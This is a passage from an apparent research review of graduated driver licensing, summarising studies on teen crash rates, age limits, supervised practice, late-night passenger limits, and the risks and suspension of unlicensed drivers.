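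Masten and colleagues note that most studies of a single state or province found larger reductions, of 20% to 40%. These studies often counted crashes of every kind, so their results are not directly comparable with national figures for fatal crashes. Places where crashes fell sharply may also have been more likely to publish an evaluation. The national studies avoid that problem, but Masten and colleagues criticize many of them for weak designs and poor control of other influences.

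Every state had adopted some form of graduated licensing by 2011, so newer national studies can only compare stronger laws with weaker ones. Teenage driving has also changed. *Driving Among High School Students* (Shults, Olsen and Williams, 2015) reports that the number of drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes fell by 55% between 2004 and 2013, from 5,724 to 2,568. It lists safer vehicles, later licensing and less driving as possible causes alongside graduated licensing. The fall is much larger than most studies attribute to the laws, and estimates from the 1990s and 2000s may not apply to the smaller group of teenagers who drive now.

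### Queensland's stricter rules

Most of this evidence comes from places where people can drive alone at about 16. In Queensland the minimum is 17, and many of the rules apply until 25. The state already had a three-stage system, so its 2007 reform tests the effect of stricter rules rather than of graduated licensing itself. The reform doubled the minimum learner period to 12 months and required 100 hours of supervised practice. It also added limits on phones, powerful cars and young passengers late at night.

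*Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* reports that new drivers' rate of crashes causing injury or death was flat before the reform and then fell by 13.1% a year. The rate is per license and includes learners. Because the reform kept people in the learner stage longer, and learners rarely crash, part of the fall could reflect a larger share of learners.

The crash rate per license among drivers in the restricted stage alone is a better measure. It fell by 9.3% a year after the reform, compared with 6.7% among fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29. The researchers chose that comparison group because the global recession, which began at about the same time, might have especially affected young adults. Since the rate fell in both groups, most of the improvement probably had causes other than the reform, but the rate did fall faster among new drivers.

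There is little sign that the reform achieved its purpose of reducing deaths and serious injuries. Serious crashes fell by 3.6% a year among drivers in the restricted stage and by 2.4% among the older group. Given the earlier trends, this small difference does not look like a benefit of the reform.

| Serious crashes per license | Yearly change before July 2007 | Yearly change after | Difference |
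|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the restricted stage | +2.2% | −3.6% | 5.8 points |
| Fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29 | +3.0% | −2.4% | 5.4 points |

*Crashes in which someone died or was admitted to hospital. The yearly changes before the reform follow from the study's monthly estimates.*

The trend improved by almost the same amount in both groups. The trend in new drivers' share of all serious crashes in the state did not change. A 2009 evaluation had suggested a 13% reduction in fatal and serious crashes, but it had only about two years of data from after the reform, when many learners were still under transitional rules.

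### Safer driving or less driving

Crashes per person and crashes per licensed driver can both fall just because people drive less. If 40 of every 100 teenagers drive before a law and 32 drive after it, crashes per teenager fall by 20 percent even if those who drive crash as often as drivers did before.

| Among 100 teenagers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 40 | 32 |
| Miles each drives in a year | 5,000 | 4,500 |
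| Total miles | 200,000 | 144,000 |
| Crashes per million miles | 20 | 20 |
| **Crashes in a year** | 4 | 2.88 |
| **Crashes per 100 drivers** | 10 | 9 |

*Invented figures.*

In the table, crashes fall by 28% although each mile of driving is as dangerous as before. The rate per licensed driver also falls, by 10%, because each driver drives less. The Cochrane review found that crashes fell less per licensed driver than per person wherever the same study reported both, so some of the benefit came from having fewer drivers. But as the table shows, the rate per licensed driver can also fall without driving becoming safer.

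Few surveys have good data on miles driven, the obvious measure of how much teenagers drive. The national travel survey included too few teenagers for reliable state figures and took place only about every five years. In *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) instead used police reports of two-car crashes in 12 states from 1990 to 2005.

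Their method relies on who crashes into whom. Let *N* be the number of teenagers on the road divided by the number of adults, and let *θ* be a teenager's chance of causing a crash when two cars meet, divided by an adult's. If drivers meet one another at random, crashes between two teenagers, between a teenager and an adult, and between two adults should occur in the proportions

*N²θ : N(1 + θ) : 1*

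If fewer teenagers drive, crashes between two teenagers fall faster than crashes between a teenager and an adult, because encounters between two teenagers are proportional to the square of the number of teenage drivers. Safer driving by teenagers produces a different pattern. Suppose there is one teenager on the road for every ten adults, and each teenager is three times as likely as an adult to cause a crash.

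| | Two teenagers | Teenager and adult | Two adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Half as many teenagers on the road | 7.5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Teenagers half as likely to cause a crash | 15 | 250 | 1,000 |

*Invented figures.*

Squaring the number of mixed crashes and dividing by the product of the other two numbers gives (1 + *θ*)²/*θ*, which does not depend on *N*. In the table, this ratio starts at 5.33 and stays there when half the teenagers stop driving, but it drops to 4.17 when the teenagers drive more safely. Researchers can therefore estimate relative risk without knowing how many miles anyone drove.

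Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway found that graduated licensing reduced crashes at ages 15 to 17 by limiting how much teenagers drove, not by improving how they drove. The reduction in driving was mainly at night, and the strictest laws had the largest effect. They also found that teenagers who had been through graduated licensing did not drive better later, although an earlier draft with the same title (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway 2008) had tentatively reported a long-term improvement.

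The method's weak point is its assumption that drivers meet at random. Teenagers tend to drive to the same places at the same times, which produces extra crashes between them and makes their relative risk look lower than it is. If a night limit reduces this clustering, their estimated risk will rise, which could hide a real improvement in their driving. The researchers tested how sensitive their results were to this assumption. The method also excludes single-car crashes, which are common among beginners.

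In *The association of graduated driver licensing with miles driven*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2015) pooled the travel surveys across the country and reached a partly different conclusion. Sixteen-year-olds under graduated licensing had 37% fewer fatal crashes per person. They drove 21% fewer miles and had 17% fewer fatal crashes per mile, so about half the benefit came from less driving and half from the lower crash rate per mile. But the confidence interval for the rate per mile runs from a 35% reduction to a 6% increase. Drivers aged 17 and 18 showed no sign of a lower rate per mile.

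A lower crash rate per mile might not mean better drivers, because limits on night driving and passengers remove some of the most dangerous miles. The two studies provide good evidence that graduated licensing reduces how much teenagers drive, but much weaker evidence that it improves how well they drive. Preventing deaths by keeping teenagers at home still counts, but unlike better driving, it reduces their mobility.

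### More fatal crashes at 18

If graduated licensing mainly postpones driving, it may also postpone some crashes. Masten, Foss and Marshall looked for this effect in fatal crashes from 1986 to 2007 in all 50 states and the District of Columbia (*Journal of the American Medical Association*; abstract in State of Connecticut, *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers*, 2011). Compared with systems that had none of the main elements of graduated licensing, programs that limited both night driving and passengers had 26% fewer fatal crashes per person at age 16 but 12% more at age 18.

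| Age | Fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Rate with a strong program ÷ rate without (95% interval) | Implied change per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.84) | −7.3 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.01) | −3.3 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.23) | +5.5 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.13) | +2.2 |

*First three columns from Masten, Foss and Marshall. The last column multiplies the rate by the estimated change, and is approximate because the rates are averages over places with and without graduated licensing.*

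The percentage increase at 18 is less than half the percentage fall at 16, but 18-year-olds have many more fatal crashes, so the increase offsets about three-quarters of the benefit at 16. For ages 16 to 19 combined, Masten, Foss and Marshall estimated a 3% reduction, with an interval from an 8% reduction to a 3% increase, which is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none.

The laws were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds, according to MDedge's *Graduated Driver Licensing Cuts Younger Teens' Fatal Crashes*. In a dissertation covering all four ages from 16 to 19, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, Masten (2011) estimated that special licensing rules for teenagers had kept a net 544 drivers out of fatal crashes over 12 years, 470 of them because of three-stage programs. Those 470 amount to about 40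 a year nationwide, compared with more than 5,000 drivers aged 16 to 19 who were in fatal crashes in 2004 alone.

Several things could explain an increase in crash rates at 18. Teenagers may wait until their 18th birthday to avoid the rules, then start driving with no restrictions and perhaps little practice. Those licensed at 16 or 17 will have driven less by 18 than they would have without the rules. Even if nobody drives any worse, later licensing means more 18-year-olds are in their dangerous first months of driving alone.

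The New Jersey figures suggest that this last reason is not enough on its own. Beginners there who had just turned 18 crashed about 1.5 times as often as people of the same age with a year's experience. At that ratio, the overall crash rate at 18 would rise by 12% only if about a quarter of all 18-year-old drivers had no experience instead of a year's. The figures cover crashes of every severity, though, and the gap might be wider for fatal ones.

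It is also uncertain whether the increase in fatal crashes at 18 is real. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites a second national study, by Fell and colleagues, that also linked strong programs to more fatal crashes at that age. But a 2013 review by Zhu and colleagues combined four studies of individual states or provinces and found no change at 18, with an interval from a 5% reduction to a 4% increase. That review counted injury crashes as well as fatal ones, so both results could be right. The 2015 review for NHTSA led by Masten found no reliable change at 18 or 19.

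Two other studies do little to show whether graduated licensing increases fatal crashes among people aged 18 to 20. Dee and colleagues found 2% fewer deaths in this age group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their data ended in 2002, when many people of that age had learned to drive under the old rules. In 2015, Zhu and colleagues estimated 7% fewer fatal crashes per person at 18, but their uncertainty interval includes both a large reduction and the 12% increase that Masten, Foss and Marshall found.

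An increase in fatal crashes at 18 is therefore plausible but not established. The studies do agree that there is no clear benefit at 18. If teenagers learned to drive better under graduated licensing, their crash rates should stay lower after the restrictions end, and nobody has shown convincingly that they do.

The researchers who found the increase in fatal crashes at 18 still supported graduated licensing. In UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011), Marshall says the programs work but miss a chance to save more teenagers. Foss argues for stronger programs because they were associated with a much larger benefit at 16 and little more harm at 18. In Masten's dissertation, fatal crashes were 16% to 26% lower at 16 and 10% to 12% higher at 18, depending on the number of restrictions. If teenagers were waiting to get licensed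 mainly to avoid the restrictions, one might have expected the increase at 18 to grow more as restrictions were added.

### Extending the rules to older new drivers

One response is to stop exempting new drivers from graduated licensing when they turn 18. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites an estimate that about a third of new young drivers in the United States get their license at 18 or later. Outside New Jersey, the rules did not apply to them. Extending the rules would cover their first months of driving alone and remove the incentive to wait until 18.

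Ohio's records suggest that the exemption may matter. Walshe and colleagues found that the first-year crash rate was 19% lower for people licensed at 16, and 6% lower for those licensed at 17, than for those licensed at 18. The younger applicants also did better on the license examination. But they had compulsory training too, so these figures do not isolate the effect the restrictions would have on 18-year-olds.

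New Jersey's rules appear to have reduced crashes at 18 as well as at younger ages. This is the most direct American evidence for extending graduated licensing to older beginners, but it comes from a single state. The main review of graduated licensing, by Russell and colleagues, included only drivers under 20, even from places such as Ontario that apply the rules to beginners of every age, so it provides no evidence about people who start driving at 25. Queensland's results are relevant because its rules cover new drivers into their twenties, but they are stronger evidence that the rules reduce crashes in general than that they reduce serious ones.

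The case for extending graduated licensing to older new drivers also depends on why people start late. Someone who waits to avoid a passenger limit might start earlier if waiting no longer helped, or might put off driving until 21 if that became the new cutoff. People who wait because they cannot afford a car would wait under any rules, so any benefit to them would have to come from the restrictions themselves or from a longer learner period.

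Most of the known benefit comes from reducing driving, which adults may find harder to accept than 16-year-olds do. A 19-year-old is more likely to work a late shift or have a child to drive, and less likely to get a lift from a parent. States could exempt necessary trips or apply only some of the rules. In 2010, for example, Queensland extended its ban on driving with any alcohol to learners and new drivers of all ages, but left its night passenger limit applying only to those under 25.

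## Evidence on single rules: age, supervised practice, night driving and passengers

Legislatures rarely change one licensing rule at a time. *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers* (Moore and Morris, 2022) lists five changes that New South Wales made in July 2007. The state doubled the minimum time on a learner permit to 12 months, raised the required practice from 50 hours to 120, banned learners and new drivers from using cell phones, began automatically suspending first-year drivers caught speeding, and limited the passengers they could carry late at night. A before-and-after count could not show which change was responsible for any later fall in crashes.

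Researchers have a few ways to separate the effect of one rule from the effects of others. They can compare many states whose rules differ in strictness and use a statistical model to estimate each rule's effect, which works only if enough states combined the rules differently. They can also study a sudden change that affected some people or some hours of the day and not others, or compare people just below an age limit with people just above it, who differ in little except what the law lets them do.

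### The minimum driving age

Huh and Reif (2020), in *Teenage Driving, Mortality, and Risky Behaviors*, compared American teenagers on either side of the legal age for driving alone. That age was usually 16, but it ranged from 14 to 18 between states and over time. They used records of 501,193 teenage deaths from 1983 to 2014, which gave each person's month of birth. Their model is, in essence,

*Y = c + αA + βP + γAP + δD*

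where *Y* is the death rate at a given age in months and *A* is the number of months from the legal driving age. *P* is 1 from that age onward and 0 before it. The constant *c* and the slope *α* describe the trend before the legal age, *γ* is any change in the slope, and *β* is the sudden jump. *D* is 1 only in the month when teenagers reach the legal age. It sets that month aside because the records do not show whether someone who died in it was already old enough to drive.

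At the legal driving age, road deaths jumped by 4.92 a year per 100,000 teenagers, or 44%. Deaths from all causes jumped by 5.84 per 100,000, or 15%, so road deaths made up most of the increase. Many states also let teenagers leave school at 16, and federal law lets them work from that age, but neither work nor school leaving changed noticeably at the driving age. The results were similar in states with a driving age other than 16.

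Poisoning deaths, mostly drug overdoses, rose by 76% among girls but did not clearly change among boys. Huh and Reif suggest that driving may make drugs easier to get or change teenagers' social lives, but they could not test either explanation. The increase is too large to be a chance result of testing many outcomes, though it amounts to only 0.75 deaths per 100,000 girls a year.

Road deaths jumped at the cutoff even though the share of teenagers with a license rose by only about 19 percentage points. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra miles driven gives 10 to 15 deaths per 100 million miles, six to nine times the national average. A year later the rate was about 40% lower. The method probably misses some of the harm, since a 15-year-old killed in a 16-year-old friend's car counts among those too young to drive.

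Huh and Reif estimate that raising the driving age by one year would have saved 282 lives a year, including other people killed in crashes with these drivers. This estimate is less certain than the jump in deaths at the minimum driving age, because it assumes that the effect measured at that age holds for a whole year and does not account for deaths that a higher age would only postpone. Later starters in New Jersey had a lower peak in crashes, so some, but not all, of the reduction in deaths would probably last. The jump has also shrunk since the mid-1990s, as fewer teenagers get a license early.

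Masten partly accounted for this postponement in his 2011 dissertation by totaling the drivers in fatal crashes across ages 16 to 19. Across the states, the largest net reductions were associated with a minimum age of 16 for the learner permit, 16.5 to 17 for driving alone and 17 to 17.4 for a full license. So a modest delay seems to do more than postpone deaths. This doesn't settle whether the delay is worth the lost mobility, and Reif says in *License to die* (American Economic Association, 2021) that it is not obvious whether the best rules would be stricter or looser than today's.

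### Longer learner permits

Huh and Reif found no jump in deaths at the age when teenagers could get a learner permit. Supervised driving adds so little risk that lengthening the supervised period would be worthwhile even if the benefit were small.

Masten's comparison of states supports a minimum permit period of 9 to 12 months. But a teenager who gets a permit at 16 and must hold it for nine months cannot drive alone until 16 and three-quarters, so the benefit may come from starting to drive alone later rather than from the practice.

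Germany offers a better test of supervised practice because its program left the age for driving alone at 18. From 2004, German states began letting people take the driving test early and then drive at 17 with an experienced adult beside them, a parent in 97% of cases. Schade and Heinzmann (2013), in *Summative Evaluation of Accompanied Driving from Age 17*, surveyed about 9,000 people who had done this for at least three months and 10,000 who had got a license soon after turning 18. In their first year of driving alone, the accompanied drivers had 17% fewer crashes per driver and 22% fewer per kilometer, after adjustment for sex, education and access to a car.

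People chose whether to take part, so the groups may have differed in ways the survey missed, such as caution or how closely their parents watched them. The groups also responded to the survey at different rates, 44% against 25%. To address this difference, Schade and Heinzmann checked official traffic-offense records for another 75,000 drivers, who did not know they were being studied. At-fault crashes were 19% lower among those who had driven with an adult at 17 (confidence interval 11% to 26%). Differences in who answered the survey cannot explain this result, but differences in who chose to practice still could.

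Drivers who had covered more distance with an adult crashed less, which is consistent with practice helping, but keener and more careful families may also have practiced more. The distances were modest, and about half the men and 60% of the women covered less than 1,000 kilometers. The benefit had almost disappeared by the end of the second year of driving alone, perhaps because drivers who had practiced less had caught up. Practice with an adult seems to reduce beginners' crashes during their riskiest period without making them permanently better drivers.

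In 1993, Sweden lowered the age for supervised practice from 17 and a half to 16 and kept the age for driving alone at 18. Schade and Heinzmann report that early starters had 24% to 27% fewer crashes than other new drivers, after adjustment for education, age and the general trend. The unadjusted differences were much larger, which shows how much self-selection can matter.

Because these programs were voluntary, they do not show what happens when everyone has to take part. Since 2021, Switzerland has required a 12-month learner period for people who get their permit before turning 20. It lowered the permit age to 17 so that they could still drive alone at 18. The Swiss roads office (ASTRA)'s *Evaluation der Neuregelung der Lernphase im Rahmen der Fahrausbildung* (2026) found that learners did about 10 more hours of private practice, and that injury crashes in the first year of driving alone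 fell by 18% per person who had taken out a permit. It concludes that safety has very probably improved.

That conclusion looks too strong. The rate in the comparison group, people who got their permit at 20 to 22, also fell, by 10%. ASTRA treats this as no change because it was not statistically significant, but the group had only 241 crashes in total. Dividing one change by the other leaves a reduction of about 10%, with a rough confidence interval from a 31% reduction to a 19% increase. The crash data also stopped at the end of 2024, when some people under the new rule had not yet driven alone for a full year, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. In ASTRA's survey, the share of new drivers reporting a crash, near miss or other dangerous situation was 40% before the change and 42% after.

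### Required hours of practice

The evidence for requiring a minimum number of practice hours is weaker, though it seems a more direct way to get people to practice. In Masten's dissertation, it was the only main component of graduated licensing for which no setting was associated with a net reduction in fatal crashes, and the best result came from requiring no hours.

New South Wales raised the supervised practice required of learner drivers from zero to 50 hours in 2000 and to 120 hours in 2007. The economists Kettlewell and Siminski studied both changes by comparing people born just early enough to avoid each new rule with people born just too late. The 50-hour rule cut the risk of a crash in the first year of driving alone by about 23%. The increase to 120 hours brought no further benefit. The Conversation's *120 hours of supervised learner driving* describes the 120-hour requirement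 as one of the highest in the world.

The second result is also evidence against longer permits, since the minimum permit period doubled at the same time. *The impact of changes to the NSW graduated driver licensing system* (Siskind, Faulks and Sheehan, 2019) compared learners from before and after the 2007 reform and, according to Moore and Morris, also found no change in crashes. This is hard to reconcile with the German results. Perhaps learners get most of what a supervisor can teach in the first few dozen hours, which New South Wales learners were already driving before the reform.

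Masten and the Australian economists disagree about moderate hours requirements, and enforcement may explain why. A rule about hours can work only if it changes how much people drive, and Connecticut's increase apparently did not. Families keep the log, so some recorded hours may never have been driven. An agency can check the date on a permit much more easily than the hours in a log.

### Late-night passengers in New South Wales

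Moore and Morris studied the passenger rule in the 2007 reform. Since July of that year, first-year drivers under 25 in New South Wales have not been allowed to carry more than one passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 4:59 a.m. Before the rule, late-night crashes with two or more passengers made up 2.8% of first-year drivers' crashes but accounted for 18.3% of the deaths in all first-year drivers' crashes. American figures that Moore and Morris cite explain the high share of deaths. Per mile, teenage drivers are more than 50 times as likely to die late at night with several friends in the car as alone in the daytime.

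To study a late-night passenger limit, researchers linked license records to police crash reports from 2004 to 2014 for about 870,000 new drivers. For crashes with two or more passengers, they compared the change late at night with the change in the daytime, when the limit did not apply. Four other reforms applied at all hours, so this comparison should largely remove their effects.

Late-night crashes with two or more passengers fell by 57%, and the number of people killed or hospitalized in them fell by 58%. With drivers aged 25 to 39 as a second comparison group, the reductions were 55% and 53%. Among deaths in first-year drivers' crashes, the share that occurred during the restricted hours with a restricted number of passengers fell from 18.3% to 4.3%.

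Moore and Morris found no increase in late-night crashes among first-year drivers with one passenger or none, as there might have been if teenagers had shifted the risk by, for instance, taking two cars instead of one. Those crashes did not fall either, so the phone ban and the speeding suspensions, which would also have affected people driving alone, probably do not explain the drop in late-night crashes with several passengers. Crashes with several passengers also fell by 15% between 8 p.m. and 11 p.m., before the limit began each night, presumably because some outings that would have run past 11 never started.

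The rule prevented about five deaths per 100,000 drivers in their first year of driving. That is close to Huh and Reif's estimate for raising the driving age by a year, but the rule did not reduce the number of teenagers who got licenses. Passengers and other road users, not the new drivers, accounted for 96% of the reduction in deaths and hospital stays.

### What lasted after the limit ended

The passenger limit ends when a driver moves to the next license, which is possible after a year, but crashes of the kind the limit targets stayed lower for much longer.

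| Year of driving alone | Change in late-night crashes with two or more passengers |
|---|---|
| 1 | −59% |
| 2 | −44% |
| 3 | −24% |
| 4 | −15% (could be chance) |

*Drivers always subject to the rule compared with drivers never subject to it, from Moore and Morris.*

Many people took a few months to change licenses, so part of the second-year effect may come from drivers who were still restricted. This delay can hardly explain the third-year effect.

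The lasting effect seems to have been less risky travel rather than better driving. Moore and Morris looked at collisions in which the other driver was to blame, since their number should depend mainly on how much the new driver is on the road. These collisions fell about as much as those the new driver caused, both in the first year and later. So new drivers were making fewer late-night trips with a carload of friends, even after the law allowed them. Missing this driving in the first year did not make them noticeably worse at it afterward.

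Moore and Morris think habit is a likely reason. Some drivers had already spent part of their first year without the limit when it took effect. Their late-night crashes with several passengers fell by 40% under the rule and by 17% in later years, a drop that could be due to chance. Both drops were smaller than those among drivers restricted from the start. This fits the idea that drivers keep their first routines, but the differences between the two groups were not quite statistically significant.

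The law may also have changed what teenagers thought was normal or safe. The first-year effect grew from 36% when the rule was new to around 60% two years later, and the share of drivers caught breaking it halved. Second-year drivers may also go out with friends who are still restricted. The study cannot separate these explanations, because crash records would look much the same whether a driver had formed a habit or was following the custom of a group.

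A second hint that effects persist comes from Germany, which bans new drivers from driving after drinking any alcohol. About ten years after the ban began, *Long-term effectiveness of the ban on alcohol for novice drivers*, from the federal highway research institute (BASt), reported that people who had once been subject to it were less likely to drive after drinking. American studies of broader restrictions have mostly found no lasting effect. Moore and Morris suggest that a narrow ban is easier to accept because it leaves most driving unrestricted. Late-night trips with several passengers make up only about 0.5% of adults' trips.

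### Ranking the rules

Evidence on ordinary night curfews and all-day passenger limits is more mixed than the Australian result. Masten found the largest net reductions with a curfew starting at 11 p.m. and a limit of one teenage passenger for at least six months. But Moore and Morris cite a 2019 study by the economist Gregory Gilpin, which found that neither rule had an effect in the United States after accounting for the number of teenagers with licenses. If Gilpin is right, the American rules work mainly by discouraging teenagers from getting licenses.

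The table ranks the rules by how well the evidence isolates their effect, not by how many lives they save.

| Rule | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Late-night limit on young passengers | Deaths and hospital stays from the targeted crashes more than halved, with no sign of displacement | Only one state |
| 2. Minimum driving age | Road deaths jump by 44% at the legal age across the United States | A higher age would postpone some deaths |
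| 3. Longer supervised period | 17% to 27% fewer crashes in Germany and Sweden | People volunteered; no benefit in New South Wales in 2007 |
| 4. Night curfews and all-day passenger limits | Fewer fatal crashes in Masten's comparison of states | Gilpin found no effect beyond fewer licenses |
| 5. Required hours | 23% lower crash risk after the 50-hour rule | No gain from 120 hours, and none from any number in Masten's comparison |

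The passenger limit ranks first, ahead of the minimum driving age, because researchers followed the same drivers after the limit ended and found that the deaths had not simply moved to a later year. This order is debatable, since Huh and Reif's data on the driving age cover far more places and years, and a driving age clearly prevents deaths among people below it.

Other rules have little crash evidence of their own. Moore and Morris cite a 2013 study of texting bans in which crashes fell for a month or two and then returned to their earlier level with the bans still in force. They also think that the plates first-year drivers must display helped the police enforce the passenger limit, but they did not measure this. The Driver2020 trial found no fall in reported collisions among new drivers offered a telematics app that monitored their driving, but few of them used it.

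### Lifting limits for skill instead of time

All these rules end at a set age or after a set time, even though new drivers improve at very different speeds. Some places have added a test. During the years Moore and Morris studied, first-year drivers in New South Wales had to pass a hazard perception test to reach the next license, and British Columbia required a second road test until October 2026. Both places also imposed a minimum wait, so drivers could not end their restrictions early by passing, although failing could prolong them. No system with published crash results appears to have lifted restrictions solely because a driver demonstrated enough skill.

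Such a system would need a test that identifies safe drivers, and existing tests do this poorly. It might also release the people with the least practice, since learners in Switzerland who take the road test after a fairly short learner period are more likely to pass than those who take longer. Skill may also be the wrong thing to measure for some limits. The New South Wales rule saved lives because teenagers made fewer dangerous trips, and a driver who passed a test at six months would be free to start making them.

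## Records and surveys of unlicensed driving, suspension and lost mobility

Men in New Delhi bought licenses without learning to drive, and other people drive without a license. The control that licensing gives therefore depends partly on the number of unlicensed drivers and how dangerous they are.

### Fatal crashes involving drivers without a valid license

*Estimation of Fatal Crash Rates for Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers in California* (Brar, 2012) cites a 2011 finding by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that one in five fatal crashes in the United States involves a driver with no license or an invalid one. Some newer local counts are higher. New York City's transportation department linked drivers without licenses to 284 of the city's 1,059 road deaths from 2021 to 2024, or 27% (Streetsblog, 2026).

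The share of drivers without a valid license is lower than the share of crashes involving one, because a two-car crash counts even if only one driver lacks a valid license. Nationally, 14% of drivers in fatal crashes had no valid license in 2007, up from 11% in 1998. A law firm's count for 2017 to 2021, reported by Claims Journal (2024), ranges from 5.68% of drivers in New Hampshire to 24.16% in Texas. The Texas figure is probably too high. It adds up only if it includes 1,234 drivers who fit none of the count's categories of invalid license, apparently because their license status was unknown. Without them the share is 19.7%, which still includes 689 people whose license had expired.

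These shares do not show how dangerous such drivers are, because that depends on how much of the traffic they make up. In Washington State, 4% of drivers had a suspended, revoked or canceled license in June 2024, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2026). But no agency has a list of people who drive but have never applied for a license, and nobody records how far they drive.

### Inferring risk from drivers who were not at fault

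Researchers at California's Department of Motor Vehicles got around this problem by using two-car crashes in which only one driver was at fault. A driver who is waiting at a red light when another car hits them did nothing to cause the crash. Who gets hit in this way should depend mostly on who is on the road. A group's share of the not-at-fault drivers is therefore an estimate of its share of all driving, and comparing it with the group's share of the at-fault drivers gives a measure of risk:

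*crash involvement ratio = share of at-fault drivers ÷ share of not-at-fault drivers*

A ratio above 1 means the group causes more crashes than its amount of driving would suggest. Brar applied the formula to 8,770 fatal crashes in California from 1987 to 2009.

| License status | Share of at-fault drivers | Share of not-at-fault drivers | Ratio | Risk relative to valid license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
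| Valid | 77.5% | 90.1% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Suspended or revoked | 13.0% | 5.8% | 2.23 | 2.60 |
| Unlicensed | 9.5% | 4.1% | 2.34 | 2.73 |

*Two-vehicle fatal crashes between cars or pickup trucks, from Brar.*

For the same amount of driving, suspended drivers were 2.60 times as likely as licensed drivers to cause a fatal crash, and unlicensed drivers were 2.73 times as likely.

Counting every crash that "involves" an unlicensed driver can mislead. At least one driver lacked a valid license in 29% of the crashes in the same data, but a licensed driver was at fault in nearly a quarter of those. If drivers without a valid license had caused crashes at the same rate as everyone else, they would have caused about 745 crashes instead of 1,976, and the total would have been 14% lower.

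The method assumes that not-at-fault drivers are a random sample of the people on the road, which is not quite true here. When a licensed driver was at fault, 3.6% of the other drivers were unlicensed, but when an unlicensed driver was at fault, 7.9% were. Unlicensed drivers evidently tend to use the same roads at the same hours. This clustering does not explain the extra risk, because suspended and unlicensed drivers were more often at fault even in crashes with licensed drivers, where both drivers were in the same place at the same time. The suspended driver was at fault in 988 of these crashes and the licensed driver in 357, a ratio of 2.8. For unlicensed drivers the figures are 724 and 246, a ratio of 2.9.

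The estimates depend more on how researchers decide who was at fault. *Estimating the Exposure and Fatal Crash Rates of Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers* (DeYoung, Peck and Helander, 1997), an earlier California study, treated drivers as at fault if the police had cited them for a traffic violation. It estimated that suspended drivers had 3.7 times the risk of licensed drivers, and unlicensed drivers 4.9 times. Brar used the investigating officer's judgment, partly because the police often do not cite a driver who died. For the same years as the earlier study, this method gave 2.53 times for suspended drivers and 2.95 times for unlicensed drivers. With either definition, an officer who learns that one driver has no license may be quicker to blame that driver.

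The unlicensed and suspended drivers in these crashes were also younger: about 74% and 53% of them, respectively, were under 30, compared with 36% of the licensed drivers. Brar's ratios do not adjust for age, so some of the extra risk comes from youth. The ratios also exclude single-vehicle crashes, which made up 61% of the fatal crashes in the original data. They are good evidence that people who drive without a valid license are, as a group, more dangerous than other drivers, but they do not show that lacking a license causes the danger or that licensing these people would make them safer.

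### Why suspension works when most people keep driving

Most people who lose their license keep driving. DeYoung and colleagues say that studies over three decades found this, and a later California DMV report (2013) says the same. A precise figure is hard to get. The not-at-fault method estimates a group's share of driving rather than its size, and DeYoung and colleagues concluded that it was unsuited to counting suspended drivers. The number is certainly large, because about 1.9 million Californians were under suspension or revocation at any given time in 2002.

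Yet according to Brar, the department's studies have consistently found that suspension reduces later crashes and violations. The usual explanation is that suspended drivers drive less, and more carefully, to avoid being stopped by the police. A suspended driver can be far more dangerous than the average license holder but less dangerous than the same person would be with a license.

Some of the improvement might happen even without a suspension, because people tend to lose their licenses after an unusually bad spell. A convincing study therefore has to compare suspended drivers with similar offenders who kept their licenses, not just with their own earlier records.

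Since 1995, California police have been able to impound a vehicle for 30 days if they catch someone driving it while suspended or unlicensed. Brar describes a 1999 study that compared drivers whose cars were impounded with similar drivers whose cars were not. After adjustment for other differences, impoundment was associated with 25% fewer subsequent crashes among first offenders and 38% fewer among repeat offenders. Impoundment was not random, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The result is still plausible, because impoundment takes the car away from drivers who might ignore a suspension. It also takes the car away from anyone else in the household who needs it.

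### How suspension became a penalty for unpaid debts

The model license law of 1926 let states withdraw a license mainly for bad driving. California soon went further, a change that *Right or Privilege?*, a history of the state's driver licenses (Pinski, 2022), traces to court decisions in the late 1920s and early 1930s. These decisions increasingly held that driving was a privilege rather than a fundamental right. If driving is a privilege, the state needs only a legitimate public purpose to take away a license and does not have to show that the person drives badly.

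By 1929, California courts were suspending the licenses of people who had not paid damages after a car crash. Low-income drivers immediately challenged the rule, arguing that it discriminated against people who could not pay, but the courts upheld it. The rule had some connection with driving, because someone hurt by an uninsured driver might otherwise get nothing. Over the following decades, legislators extended suspension to unpaid fines, missed court dates, unpaid child support, graffiti and vandalism. Some states also have "No Pass, No Drive" laws, which tie a teenager's license to performance at school.

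The argument for these penalties is that they work as leverage. Pinski observes that the threat of suspension became more effective as adults came to depend on driving. Suspension is cheaper than jail, and someone who can afford the debt will usually pay it to keep the license. When the debt is child support, the money goes to a family that needs it.

But the threat works much less well on people who have no money. They lose their license and perhaps their way of getting to work and earning what they owe. If they drive anyway, they risk further fines or jail. Pinski adds that the police have been most likely to stop drivers from minority groups, who are therefore more likely to face these extra penalties.

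Such penalties also do little for road safety. In *An Examination of the Characteristics and Traffic Risk of Drivers Suspended/Revoked*, Gebers and DeYoung (2002) grouped all drivers whose licenses California suspended or revoked in 2001 by the reason for losing the license. They compared these drivers' crashes over the previous three years with those of a random sample of license holders.

| Group | All crashes | Crashes causing injury or death |
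|---|---|---|
| Uninsured at the time of a crash | 7.58 | 7.49 |
| Too many points for violations or crashes | 5.49 | 8.25 |
| Serious driving offense, such as reckless driving | 3.58 | 9.49 |
| Driving under the influence | 2.11 | 2.85 |
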